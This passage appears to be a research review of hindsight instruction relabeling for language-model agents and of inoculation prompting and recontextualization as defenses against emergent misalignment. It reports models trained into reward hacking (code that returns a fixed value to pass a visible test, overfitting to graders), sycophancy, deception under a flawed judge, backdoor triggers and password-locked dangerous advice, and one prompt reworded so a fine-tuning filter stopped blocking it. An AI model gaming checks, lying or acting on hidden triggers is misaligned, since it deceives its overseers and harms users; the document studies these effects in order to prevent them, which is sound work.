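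In new rooms, relabeling added 20 points to supervised fine-tuning and 14 to DPO. The gains on PlanCraft were about 4 to 5 points. On WebShop they were about 4 points for supervised fine-tuning and only 1 for DPO. Li and colleagues had expected this pattern. A WebShop run lasts at most 10 steps and ends with a single purchase, so it can achieve only one goal. In PlanCraft the agent can craft several items in one run, but crafting each one is the same type of task.

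The results also help rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the small agent was just learning from a much larger model. When the agent copied demonstrations produced by Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate in new rooms was 80%, barely above ordinary fine-tuning, whereas using the large model for relabeling helped much more.

### A quarter of the demonstrations

Expert demonstrations are expensive, so Li and colleagues also trained with fewer of them. In new rooms, agents trained with relabeling on 800 demonstrations did better than agents trained without it on more than 3,200. The scores were 92.5% and 82.8% for DPO, and 83.6% and 78.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

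According to the paper's text, relabeling "nearly doubles" the result of supervised fine-tuning at 800 demonstrations, but the paper's chart shows a rise from 55.2% to 83.6%, a factor of about 1.5.

The reduction in demonstrations needed didn't fully carry over to WebShop. No method scored above 65.5 with 1,000 of the more than 1,800 demonstrations, while DPO alone scored 69.5 with all of them.

Relabeling also takes time. On average, each training step took 12 seconds for the agent's attempts, 62 for relabeling and 24 for updating the agent. The method replaces human demonstrations with a large amount of computing, though the finished agent takes no more computing to run.

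### Which parts of the method mattered

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time from the version based on supervised fine-tuning. These are the success rates in new ALFWorld rooms:

| Version | 800 demonstrations | 1,600 | All (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Uniform sampling | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| No masking | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
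| Only the final goals of failed runs | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, relabeling without masking was hardly better than no relabeling, and in known rooms it made no difference (62.9% in both cases). A weak agent makes many back-and-forth trips, and copying them seems to cancel almost all the benefit of the correct labels. A better agent makes fewer detours, so masking matters less.

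The last row comes closest to earlier methods, which relabel only failures and use only the final outcome. With all demonstrations, this version did worse than no relabeling. Li and colleagues explain that a stronger agent fails less often, which leaves fewer runs to relabel. That accounts for the lack of improvement but not for the loss of eight points. The score may have dropped because the remaining failures came from a narrow set of instructions, so the agent kept training on similar examples.

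These differences are large, but success rates on this benchmark can vary a lot. For instance, DPO alone did better in new rooms with 800 demonstrations (74.6%) than with 1,600 (67.9%).

### Errors in the labels, and too many easy goals

Ten percent of the sampled labels were wrong. In one, the agent took a tomato to the fridge and cooled it but never put it there, and the relabeler wrote "put a cool tomato in fridge". This kind of error probably does less harm than confusing a tomato with a potato, because the actions shown as relevant are all correct steps toward the labeled goal and only the final one is missing.

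The mix of goals in the relabeled data is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues examined the agent trained with 800 demonstrations. Instructions to put one object somewhere and instructions to put two there were about equally common in the expert data. In the relabeled data, one-object goals were about twice as common as two-object goals, since every run that places two objects first places one. Goals to examine an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent rarely does this by accident.

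The agent's success rates followed the same order. It always succeeded at putting one object somewhere, succeeded more than 80% of the time when it had to clean, heat or cool the object first, and did noticeably worse with two objects. Its success rate was lowest for examining objects, at about 55%. Relabeling isn't the only cause, because examining is also the rarest goal in the expert demonstrations.

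Weighting examples by length helps a little, since placing two objects takes more actions than placing one. A trainer could also sample examples so that the mix of goal types matches the expert data. But neither approach can supply examples of something the agent never does, and the agent would have to explore differently to produce them.

All of these benchmarks have a known set of goals that are harmless and equally valuable. Li and colleagues warn that a real agent might achieve something useless or malicious. If an agent told to tidy a folder deletes it instead, "delete this folder" is an accurate label, and the run is an efficient demonstration of how to do that. They suggest comparing each hindsight goal with the user's instruction to estimate its value, and using a safety model to filter out harmful goals.

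### Exploring first and writing the instruction afterwards

An agent can also produce useful runs without any instruction. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) let a language model explore a website freely, then had it write an instruction for what it had done. This resembles instruction backtranslation because there is no failed instruction to replace, but here the model produced the behavior itself.

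Free exploration is often so aimless that no sensible instruction describes it. Murty and colleagues therefore have the labeler write an instruction for each run and an agent try to follow it. If the new run doesn't match the instruction well enough, the labeler writes another instruction for the new run. This repeats until a filter accepts an instruction and its run, for up to five rounds. Over the rounds, the runs become easier to describe with a short instruction, and an error in one round can disappear in the next.

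When a user gives the agent an instruction, the system finds accepted pairs with similar instructions and adds them to the prompt as examples, without fine-tuning the model on them. On ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages with things to click and fill in, the average score rose from 46.8 without examples to 53.0 with examples whose instructions were written once, and to 61.0 with examples from repeated rounds. On questions that require several tools, the gain was only about 2 points. The examples helped most where the agent had to learn how a page worked, such as how to operate a date picker.

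*NNetNav* (2024) also starts with exploration and writes the instructions afterwards. It gives each exploring agent a description of a plausible user to make the runs more varied. Another prompted model judges whether what changed on the site matches the new instruction.

Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of BAGEL that fine-tunes the agent on a fixed set of relabeled runs. In new ALFWorld rooms, the BAGEL version scored 87% and their method scored 96%. They attribute the difference to collecting new runs as the agent improves. But BAGEL also writes only one instruction per run and doesn't mask any actions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the new runs contributed.

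### Two judges for every instruction

ALFWorld's six goal types make it fairly easy to name what a run achieved. On real websites, the hindsight instruction could be almost anything, which leaves the relabeler more room for error. To reduce such errors, AgentHER, the pipeline that Ding published in March 2026, accepts a hindsight instruction only if the observations support it and two different language models each judge with enough confidence that the run fulfils it.

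After discarding the worst runs, the pipeline extracts a list of facts the agent found and things it accomplished. GPT-4o-mini uses this list to write a new instruction that sounds like a real request and is about as complex as the original. Qwen2.5-72B then checks the new instruction against the full run. If either model's confidence is below the threshold, the relabeler tries again, up to three attempts in total.

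The published algorithm has a gap in this safeguard. When no attempt passes both judges, the algorithm can still accept an instruction for which the relabeler's own confidence was slightly below the threshold. The second judge only checks instructions above the threshold, so an instruction accepted this way enters the training data without its review.

The pipeline made training examples from 2,144 of 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Three human raters judged 97.1% of a sample to be valid when two models had checked the examples, compared with 94.1% when only one had. These rates correspond to about 4 invalid examples out of 137 and 10 out of 169, so the benefit of the second judge is uncertain. The raters also judged more than a third of the rejected examples to be valid, so the filter discards usable data.

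In one of the paper's examples, two judges missed an error in the agent's answer. The original instruction asked for a user's open issues on GitLab, a site for software projects, that hadn't been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, but filtered for those updated in the last 30 days and got 8. It answered that there were 8 open issues, all recent. The hindsight instruction asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the agent's page had listed all 11, even though the answer reported only 8.

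But the agent's answer mentions only 8 issues and omits three that it found during the run. Those three appear to be exactly the ones the user originally wanted. Training on this run would teach the model to leave out issues it had found. When an instruction asks for an answer, the observations must support the instruction and the agent's answer must also be correct.

### What AgentHER's gains consist of

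Ding fine-tuned four models on the relabeled runs together with successful ones and tested them on 200 WebArena tasks that he had kept out of the data collection. He also used ToolBench, where agents call online services. Compared with training on successes only, relabeling added 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. These are some of the WebArena results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Success |
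|---|---|
| Failed runs with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabeled with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Relabeled without a confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| Relabeled, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.0% |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% |

Training on runs relabeled with random instructions still worked better than training only on successful runs. A model can't learn to follow instructions from labels unrelated to the run, so 2.6 points of the gain probably come from something else, such as more practice with the format of web actions. Correct labels account for the 6.1 points between random relabeling and the full method. Without the confidence threshold, 15% of the labels were invalid, but the result was still better than training only on successful runs.

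The last 2.5 points come from DPO, which Ding uses to train the model to make the same run more probable under the hindsight instruction than under the original one. Hindsight instruction Replay makes the same comparison by keeping the failed pair in the data with a reward of 0.

AgentHER relabels only failures and trains on the whole run, without masking detours. Its first round uses failures from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Ding collected new failures from the fine-tuned model and repeated the process, success rose to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding, from their ablations, that a method trained only on failures has less to learn from as the agent improves.

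Ding grouped instructions by meaning into 18 clusters and did not find that easy goals crowded out the rest. The relabeled instructions covered 14 clusters, and those from successful runs covered 11. But he compared 2,144 relabeled instructions with 500 from successful runs, and a larger sample usually covers more clusters. Coverage also doesn't measure how many examples each cluster contains, and the problem in ALFWorld was in those counts.

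Relabeling all 3,000 runs took about 26 minutes and cost about three dollars.

### Relabeled runs as notes and as a measure of credit

A relabeled run can be useful even if no model trains on it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses such runs to build a written collection of advice, such as how to export a document as a PDF. A language model writes a new task for a failed run, and the agent attempts that task from scratch. About half of these attempts succeed. Other prompted models extract lessons from the runs and combine them into short documents, which the agent can look up later. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the whole system raised one agent's success rate from 53.3% to 61.7%, but this result doesn't show how much relabeling contributed.

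*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) trains a model under the original instruction and uses the relabeled prompt only to decide which actions deserve credit. After a run ends, the method replaces the task in the prompt with an instruction to reach the run's final observation. An action that becomes more probable under the new prompt, relative to the run's other actions, gets up to 20% more reward. Other actions get up to 20% less. A failed run with a reward of 0 still gets nothing, so the method doesn't turn failures into successes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RELACE completed 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.9% for a similar method without hindsight. But the two methods also discounted later rewards at very different rates (0.6 and 0.95 per step), which could explain part of the difference. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that their scores measure how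 well an action fits the outcome, not whether it caused it.

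## Asking for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt

A trainer who wants only good examples would discard a run in which an agent deleted the user's folder, even if the new label described the run accurately. But sometimes bad outputs make up most of the available data, or they also teach a skill the trainer needs. The trainer can then keep these outputs and rewrite their prompts to ask for the bad behavior, so that the model may learn to produce it only on request.

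### Insecure code for a class

Early evidence for this came from a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models on ordinary coding requests whose answers contained security holes. The models then misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment".

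The control used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. Training on this data did not produce the broad misbehavior, so the misbehavior depends on the request as well as the code.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) later retested this control in *Inoculation Prompting*. Their model trained with educational requests wrote insecure code about as often as one trained with ordinary requests, so it had still learned the narrow habit. They also sampled 100 of its answers to each of eight open questions and had another model score them. The educational model showed no broad misalignment by default, but it gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when they added the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". That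 prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful, and the model showed no misalignment under it before fine-tuning.

In October 2025, two teams published methods that deliberately use such prompts. The teams had discovered that they were testing the same idea, and both adopted Tan's suggested name, inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behavior found in the training outputs, and the trainer removes the prompt when the model is in use.

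### Requesting code that passes only one test

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs $(x, y)$ in which the output $y$ shows both a useful skill and an unwanted behavior. It adds a request for the behavior to $x$, which gives $x'$, and fine-tunes the model on $(x', y)$. At test time the model gets the ordinary $x$, without the request. The aim is for the model to then show the skill but not the unwanted behavior.

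They tried this in four settings:

| Task | Unwanted habit in the outputs | Example of an inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solving Python problems | Returning a fixed value that passes the visible test | A request for code that works only on the given test case |
| Rating restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." |
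| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's proposed answer | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." |
| Replying persuasively to Reddit posts | Harassment | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

In the coding task, suppose a problem asks for a function that doubles a number, and the visible test checks that 3 gives 6. The training answer is then a function that always returns 6. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, entirely on answers like this. Training with any of the four inoculation prompts led the model to solve more problems correctly and cheat less than training without one. Two of the four made it better at honest coding than it had been before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the cheating answers still taught it correct syntax and how to respond to a request.

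In the review task, every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test reviews reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance did badly. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

In the math task, the prompt's wording mattered a lot. The user's answer was always right in the training data, so agreeing caused errors only later, with users who were wrong. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers, though they usually lowered accuracy slightly. But when Wichers and colleagues told the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were correct, most of the benefit disappeared. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it kept agreeing with them.

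### A safety instruction at test time, and unrelated prompts

Inoculation worked better in all four settings than the simpler approach of leaving the training prompts alone and adding an instruction such as "Output a general solution to the problem" at test time, although not with every prompt. All the inoculation prompts for the coding and review tasks beat the test-time instruction, as did four of the five for the Reddit replies. The exception was a request for a response that would trigger a moderation system. In the math task, the best of seven test-time instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

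Inoculation also changes the prompt between training and testing, and any change might weaken what the model learned. To test this, Wichers and colleagues trained with unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#" for the coding task and "Answer in English" for the math task. For the reviews, they used a prompt that mentioned shoe size instead of ambiance. These prompts worked much worse than ones that described the habit itself, so the mismatch between training and test prompts can't explain most of the effect.

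### Prompts that elicit more protect more

Wichers and colleagues try candidate prompts on the model before fine-tuning and pick the one that most strongly elicits the unwanted behavior, which avoids training a model for each candidate. Across the prompts they tested, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behavior and how well it later protected against it was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, 0.57 for the math task, and 0.57 for the coding task with a different model, Mixtral.

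They derive this rule from a simple model of training. Let $b_0$ be how strongly the original model shows the habit under an ordinary prompt, $b_{x'}$ how strongly it shows the habit under the inoculation prompt, and $b^*$ the level in the training outputs. They assume that training brings the model to $b^*$ under the training prompt, and that a share $k$ of this change carries over to ordinary prompts. The level under ordinary prompts after training is then

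$$b_{\text{after}} = b_0 + k\,(b^* - b_{x'}).$$

Suppose that $k = 1$, the original model scores 5 out of 100 on the habit, and the training outputs score 80. Without inoculation, the training prompt is an ordinary one, so $b_{x'} = 5$ and the model's score rises to 80. If an inoculation prompt raises the original model's score to 60, training adds 20 points, and the trained model scores 25 under ordinary prompts. If the inoculation prompt raises the original model's score to 80, training adds nothing, and the score under ordinary prompts stays at 5.

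The formula applies to the useful skill too, so a good prompt should bring out the habit but not the skill. Wichers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training responses were both playful and brief, inoculating against brevity preserved nearly all of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Asking for a playful response tends to make it empathetic too, so the prompt inoculated against both. Across eight traits in these experiments, $k$ was close to 1.

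The rule failed for Qwen 2 in the coding task. None of the inoculation prompts made the original model cheat, so the formula predicted that training with them would give no protection, but it worked well. Wichers and colleagues think the original model ignored the prompts because it hadn't learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so during fine-tuning, which the formula doesn't account for. Their preliminary experiments on coding and Reddit also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

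### Naming a trait in the system prompt

Tan and colleagues put the request in the system prompt and mainly trained GPT-4.1. In their simplest dataset, the answers to math questions are in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

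They repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. When the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise.", the model inoculated against capitals wrote ordinary Spanish 96% of the time, and the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalized English 75% of the time. Without "Be concise.", the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalized English only 35% of the time. Even a harmless change to the test prompt can therefore affect how well inoculation separates the two traits.

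The wanted and unwanted traits can also come from different examples. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French, and the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added a request for Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

The emergent misalignment experiments used three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained answers that exploited flaws in how harmless tasks were graded. The third expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also made the model broadly misaligned. Training with the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets. The prompt also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

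This prompt names the broad trait that the trainer wants to keep out. It does not describe the outputs as a hindsight instruction would, since there is nothing malicious about liking recorder solos. The inoculated models kept their narrow habits and still wrote insecure code without being asked, so this prompt would not help a trainer whose main concern is the insecure code itself.

### How much the wording has to match

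With the insecure code, a more literal prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also prevented broad misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Prompts containing the word "malicious" reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with 6,000 insecure answers to requests containing a marker string and 6,000 secure answers to requests without it. Ordinary training on this data made a model misaligned when the marker appeared. Adding a system prompt during training that said the assistant is evil only when the request contains an unusual token largely prevented this. The trainer doesn't need to know the token or which examples the attacker has altered, but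 does need to suspect that there is a trigger. A prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

In another experiment, people reading the training data could not see the trait. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. System prompts that mentioned owls, even "You hate owls", prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds in general did not, so the word seems to matter more than the meaning in this case.

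Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt works because of what the model has learned to associate with it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers alone. When these answers were paired with an ordinary system prompt, the model started answering in German as Bob too, but when they were paired with "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no protection. The protection was weaker in a similar experiment that linked Alice to capital letters.

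### The prompt as an explanation for the behavior

Tan and colleagues hypothesize that the prompt accounts for the behavior, leaving less pressure for a general change in the model. Given the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", a model already assigns Spanish answers a high probability, and supervised fine-tuning makes only small changes for tokens that are already probable. Without the prompt, the same answers are improbable, and training can make them more likely by changing how the model behaves everywhere. The Alice experiment supports this, since the name gave protection only once the model associated it with German. The protection that "You hate owls" gave is harder to explain, as are the Qwen 2 results, where prompts that never produced cheating still protected against it. The Qwen 2 results don't refute the hypothesis, because a prompt could make cheating more probable without making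 it common enough to appear in a sample.

### Triggers that remain

Training on $(x', y)$ still teaches the model to produce $y$ when someone asks for it. After Tan and colleagues trained the model on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, they could easily make it misaligned again by telling it "You are evil". The prompt "You write insecure code" also caused some broad misalignment, although it had not appeared in training and is only about insecure code.

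They were surprised to get misaligned answers even with "You write secure code". A developer who wants safe code might well put that sentence in a system prompt, so this problem is more serious than the response to "You are evil". A test without a system prompt would not reveal it.

Wichers and colleagues used their inoculation prompts at test time, a kind of test that the 2023 work on "wrong answer" labels did not include. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request. An inoculated Qwen 2.5 model cheated more on request and complied more often with unrelated harmful instructions, and the review model relied more on ambiance when the prompt told it to. The inoculated Qwen 2 and Mixtral models cheated on request about as often as models trained without inoculation, and the Reddit model was less abusive when asked to be mean. Wichers and colleagues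 suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Other tests used training data that didn't contain the habit the prompt asked for. Performance on the tasks themselves did not drop significantly, but the model trained on polite Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

### Leaving some examples uninoculated

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model never gets an example of the desired behavior without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier 2026 studies that found problems of this kind. Riché and Warncke found that a fixed training prompt can tie both the desired trait and the unwanted one to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues brought back emergent misalignment with harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt.

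The remedy that Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose, stratified inoculation, requires a small set of clean examples, which show the desired trait without the unwanted one. In their experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, about 250 per dataset, and the rest showed both traits. The method has two parts:

- The mixed examples keep the inoculation prompt.
- The clean examples get varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, and the trainer repeats them until they fill 25% of the training data.

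The varied prompts include ordinary assistant prompts, irrelevant statements ("Honey can remain edible for very long periods."), requests for the opposite behavior, and explicit instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.

The experiments tested this on six combinations of traits, using five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with three training runs each. All the methods had access to the same 5% of clean examples.

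| Desired trait / unwanted trait | Desired: all inoculated | Desired: stratified | Unwanted: no inoculation | Unwanted: all inoculated | Unwanted: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 |
| French / capital letters | 52.9 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
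| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 |

Ordinary inoculation worked well for capital letters and poetic style but did little against harmful financial advice. A possible reason, based on the formula from Wichers and colleagues, is that a model with safety training may resist the prompt "You give reckless financial advice" and so still have much to learn from the training outputs.

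Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases. It also raised the score for the desired trait in five, though the gains for self-introduction and historical context could be due to chance. In the sixth case, financial advice, the use of technical terms fell by 7.8 points. A model trained only on clean financial answers scored 83.1 on technical terms, so part of that drop may be because the clean answers contain less jargon.

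### How far the unwanted trait still leaks

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured how strongly the unwanted trait appeared, on average, under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. Stratified inoculation lowered this average in every setup. For financial advice, it fell from 79.1 to 28.6, still far above the 3.9 of a model trained only on clean data. In all three setups with harmful advice, the trait was strongest under prompts worded like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice".

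For the same three setups, they measured emergent misalignment with 48 questions unrelated to the training data. These are the percentages of coherent answers that were harmful:

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | No inoculation | All inoculated | Stratified | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 3.3% | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Sports advice | 7.1% | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
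| Medical advice | 4.0% | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

The differences between stratified inoculation and clean data are too small to be reliable. Also, only about 440 of the 1,200 answers per run from the stratified models were valid and coherent, so the financial figures leave out most of their answers. A low rate among the remaining answers is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that nearly always made sense.

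### Prompts, repetition and labeling mistakes

Stratified inoculation changes both the prompts on the clean examples and how often these examples appear. To separate the two effects, Dymkiewicz and colleagues first changed only the prompts. In the financial setup, leakage (the average score under prompts that don't request the trait) was 80.5 when every example had the inoculation prompt, 61.8 when the clean examples all had the same ordinary prompt, and 44.7 when their prompts varied. But for poetic style, leakage was lowest when every example had the inoculation prompt. They then repeated the clean examples but kept the inoculation prompt on them, which improved results on average, though less than the full method did.

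The clean examples also have to demonstrate the desired trait. In the French setup, clean examples in ordinary French raised the model's French score to about 69 out of 100. When the clean examples were neither in French nor in capitals, the model learned to use French only under the inoculation prompt, and its score stayed at about 2 even though all the inoculated examples were in French.

Mislabeling a bad response as clean does more harm than the reverse, because it teaches the model to behave badly under ordinary prompts, which inoculation is supposed to prevent. When about a dozen of the 250 examples labeled clean were actually bad, average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7, and when half were bad, it rose to 58.9. Leaving clean responses under the inoculation prompt changed leakage by less than three points, even when they made up half of the responses there. Inoculating is therefore the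 safer choice when a trainer is unsure about an example. However, these errors were random, and a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad responses.

A trainer with 250 clean examples could also discard the mixed examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this by repeating the clean examples about 20 times, to match the amount of training. The resulting model leaked less than one trained with stratified inoculation (0.05 against 0.12, where 0 is the model before fine-tuning and 1 is a model trained only on mixed examples). But it retained somewhat less of the desired trait (0.91 against 0.97, where 1 is a model trained on a full set of clean data), and in the financial setup nearly half of its responses were too garbled to score. The mixed examples seem to help, but the advantage over discarding them is smaller than one would expect from the comparison with ordinary inoculation.

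### Weakening or locking the trigger

A user can still ask for the unwanted behavior directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken the model's response to such requests by replacing some of the bad outputs under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behavior under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, and a good deal of it remained when half of the outputs were replaced.

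They also tried to make the behavior depend on a password. They added a condition to the inoculation prompt on the bad examples, stating that it applied only when the rare token "dziew" was present, and gave the clean examples wrong passwords or none. In the medical setup, the score for dangerous advice was 97.1 with the inoculation prompt and the correct password, and 31.7 with the inoculation prompt alone. A provider could delete the token from users' requests before they reach the model. But this control is imperfect because the password also had an effect without the inoculation prompt. The score was 55.3 when they added the password to "You are a helpful assistant".

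## Changing the instruction between sampling and training

In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs already exist, so a trainer who wants to inoculate can change only the prompt paired with them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. Each output has a sampling prompt, which the model received when it generated the output, and a training prompt, for which the update makes that output more or less likely. The two prompts are usually identical, but the trainer can make them different.

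Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, try to keep a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward, which they call specification gaming and many others call reward hacking. Their method, recontextualization, samples outputs under a prompt that discourages this misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it.

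### One answer, two prompts

Suppose the reward comes from a judge that can't always tell when the model is lying. One round of training then works like this:

1. The trainer adds "Be honest to the user" to a request for news about a late project, and the model writes an answer.
2. The flawed judge scores the answer as usual.
3. The trainer swaps the added sentence for "lie to the user" and updates the model on the same answer with the same score.
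4. The updated model writes the next batch of answers.

With $x_s$ for the sampling prompt and $x_t$ for the training prompt, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_t), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_s).$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, $x_s = x_t$. Recontextualization also includes milder contrasts, such as sampling with "Be honest" added to the prompt and training with no added sentence.

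Azarbal and colleagues argue that a flawed reward can be hard to repair even when the trainer knows about the flaw. For example, people who rate answers tend to favor flattery, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without that preference. Sometimes the trainer has only a vague idea of the flaw, such as "overfitting to the evaluation criteria", which is enough to write a prompt but not a better scoring rule.

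### A new instruction that is often false

Hindsight relabeling picks an instruction that the output fulfils, whereas recontextualization attaches the same new prompt to every output without checking whether the output fulfils it. If the new prompt is "lie to the user" and the model answered honestly, the label is false. Robotics researchers who use relabeling work hard to avoid such labels.

In recontextualization, the false label is useful because pairing an honest answer with "lie to the user" trains the model to stay honest even when the prompt asks for lies. When a dishonest answer earns a high reward, the same label is accurate, and training on the pair reinforces lying on request, as in inoculation. Neither update reinforces lying when the instruction is to be honest.

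False labels can still do damage, because the model could infer that it should ignore instructions. In a deception experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, every answer got the instruction to lie, although only about 25% of the answers were deceptive at the start of training. In some of their experiments, models followed instructions somewhat less well after recontextualization than after ordinary training, but the differences were mostly small.

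They also suggest changing the prompt only for some outputs, depending on what the model did, and cite Hindsight Experience Replay as a precedent. In the forum discussion of their work, a reader proposed using a monitor to flag reward hacks and adding permission to hack only to the prompts for flagged outputs. Most prompts would then match what the model did. But when the monitor missed a hack, training would reinforce it under an ordinary prompt, so the model could learn to hack more subtly. The team replied that it had run some initial experiments of this kind, without a clear result.

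### Writing for the grader

The first experiment used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of requests that include a crude grading rule, such as counting keywords. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 50 responses to each request, another model scored them by the crude rule, and Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the highest-scoring responses. This is a single round of selection and imitation, not a full reinforcement learning run, but the model still writes its own training data and the flawed reward determines which responses are used.

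This training made the model exploit the grading rules more when it used ordinary prompts, but not when the training prompt was "For fun, you should try to overfit your response to the evaluation criteria." (The prompt starts with "For fun" because OpenAI's fine-tuning service otherwise blocked the dataset.) When the sampling prompt also discouraged exploits, the average hack score fell 0.34 points below the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 10, and quality stayed at about 9.2 out of 10. That drop is small, so the main result is that exploitation didn't increase.

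Training prompts that were irrelevant or discouraged the exploit didn't help. The general request to overfit worked better than a request for the specific trick that suited each task, which helps trainers who can't predict the trick.

Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming, whether the prompt discouraged exploits, encouraged them or didn't mention them.

### Why one prompt in both places doesn't help

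Wichers and colleagues proposed a formula for inoculation that may explain this. In the formula, the habit's final level depends on the gap between how often the habit appears in the training outputs and how often the original model already shows it under the training prompt. The sampling prompt changes those outputs in reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning uses a fixed set.

Suppose the original model hacks 2% of the time under a discouraging prompt, 5% under an ordinary one and 60% under a permissive one, and selection by the flawed reward adds 20 percentage points to whatever the model samples. If the whole change carries over to ordinary prompts, the final level there is

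$$b_{\text{after}} = 5 + (b_s + 20) - b_t,$$

where $b_s$ and $b_t$ are the original model's rates under the sampling and training prompts. The table gives the results, with negative values set to 0.

| Sampling prompt | Discouraging training prompt | Ordinary training prompt | Permissive training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 25% | 22% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Permissive | 83% | 80% | 25% |

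When the sampling and training prompts match, $b_s$ and $b_t$ cancel, and the model ends at 25% regardless of the wording. A permissive prompt makes the hacks less surprising, but it also makes the model produce more of them.

The made-up numbers probably understate how much a discouraging sampling prompt can do by itself. Selection can only reinforce hacks that the model samples, so it would add much less than 20 points if hacks were very rare.

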